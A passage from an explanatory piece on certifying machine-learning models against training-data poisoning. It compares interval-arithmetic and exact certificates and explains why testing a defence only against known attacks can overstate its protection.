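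Of these methods, only interval arithmetic currently scales to networks of a practical size. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) reports that each training step with this method took 53 seconds on a self-driving model, compared with 42 for ordinary training, and 0.96 seconds on retinal scans, compared with 0.10. To keep the intervals from growing too wide, Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or short training. On the MNIST digits, they trained for three gradient steps, each using all 60,000 images. On the retinal scans, they retrained only the last layer of a network, with 3,000 images of a new disease in each batch of 6,000. The certificate guaranteed at least the original network's accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 of those 3,000 images could have false labels.

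A failed certificate is not evidence that a model is vulnerable. The existing interval and step-by-step methods certified 0 percent accuracy on all the small data sets used to test the exact method, but the exact method proved on some of the same problems that the model would keep much of its accuracy under attack.

### What this means for testing a defence

Researchers usually test a defence by running known attacks against it. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, drop training examples whose gradients have few close neighbours, and report that this greatly reduces the success of leading targeted attacks, including gradient matching. This is good evidence about those attacks, but it puts no limit on the success of an attacker who knows the rule and looks for poison whose gradients have many close neighbours.

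A defence can also stop gradient ascent early without removing the worst attack. Suppose a tester always starts the attack in the one-weight example at δ = 1.5. With no defence, the ascent climbs to δ = 3 and a clean loss of 0.18. If the defender discards any point whose feature is above 2, the ascent stops at δ = 2 with a clean loss of 0.08. The tester then measures a 56 percent reduction in damage, although the worst attack, at δ = −2.414, does as much damage as before.

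A defence can also look effective because it spoils the attacker's gradient. A defender who switched to one of the training routines that gave Engstrom and colleagues useless gradients could defeat a gradient attack without making the trained model any harder to poison. A defence tested on MNIST only against TGDA with a conjugate gradient solver would also have looked more effective than it was, because TGDA with KFAC was the stronger attack.

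More starting points, more solvers and attacks designed for the defence are worth trying because they can raise the lower bound on the worst damage. But a defence is proven to help only if the dual bound with it is below the damage that some attack achieves without it. On Biopsy with 10 percent poison, for example, the best known attack causes a loss of 57.7. A defence that cut this to 45 in an ordinary test would appear to reduce the damage by 22 percent. If the dual bound for the defended model were still 70, the worst attack on it could do more damage than any attack yet found on the undefended model.
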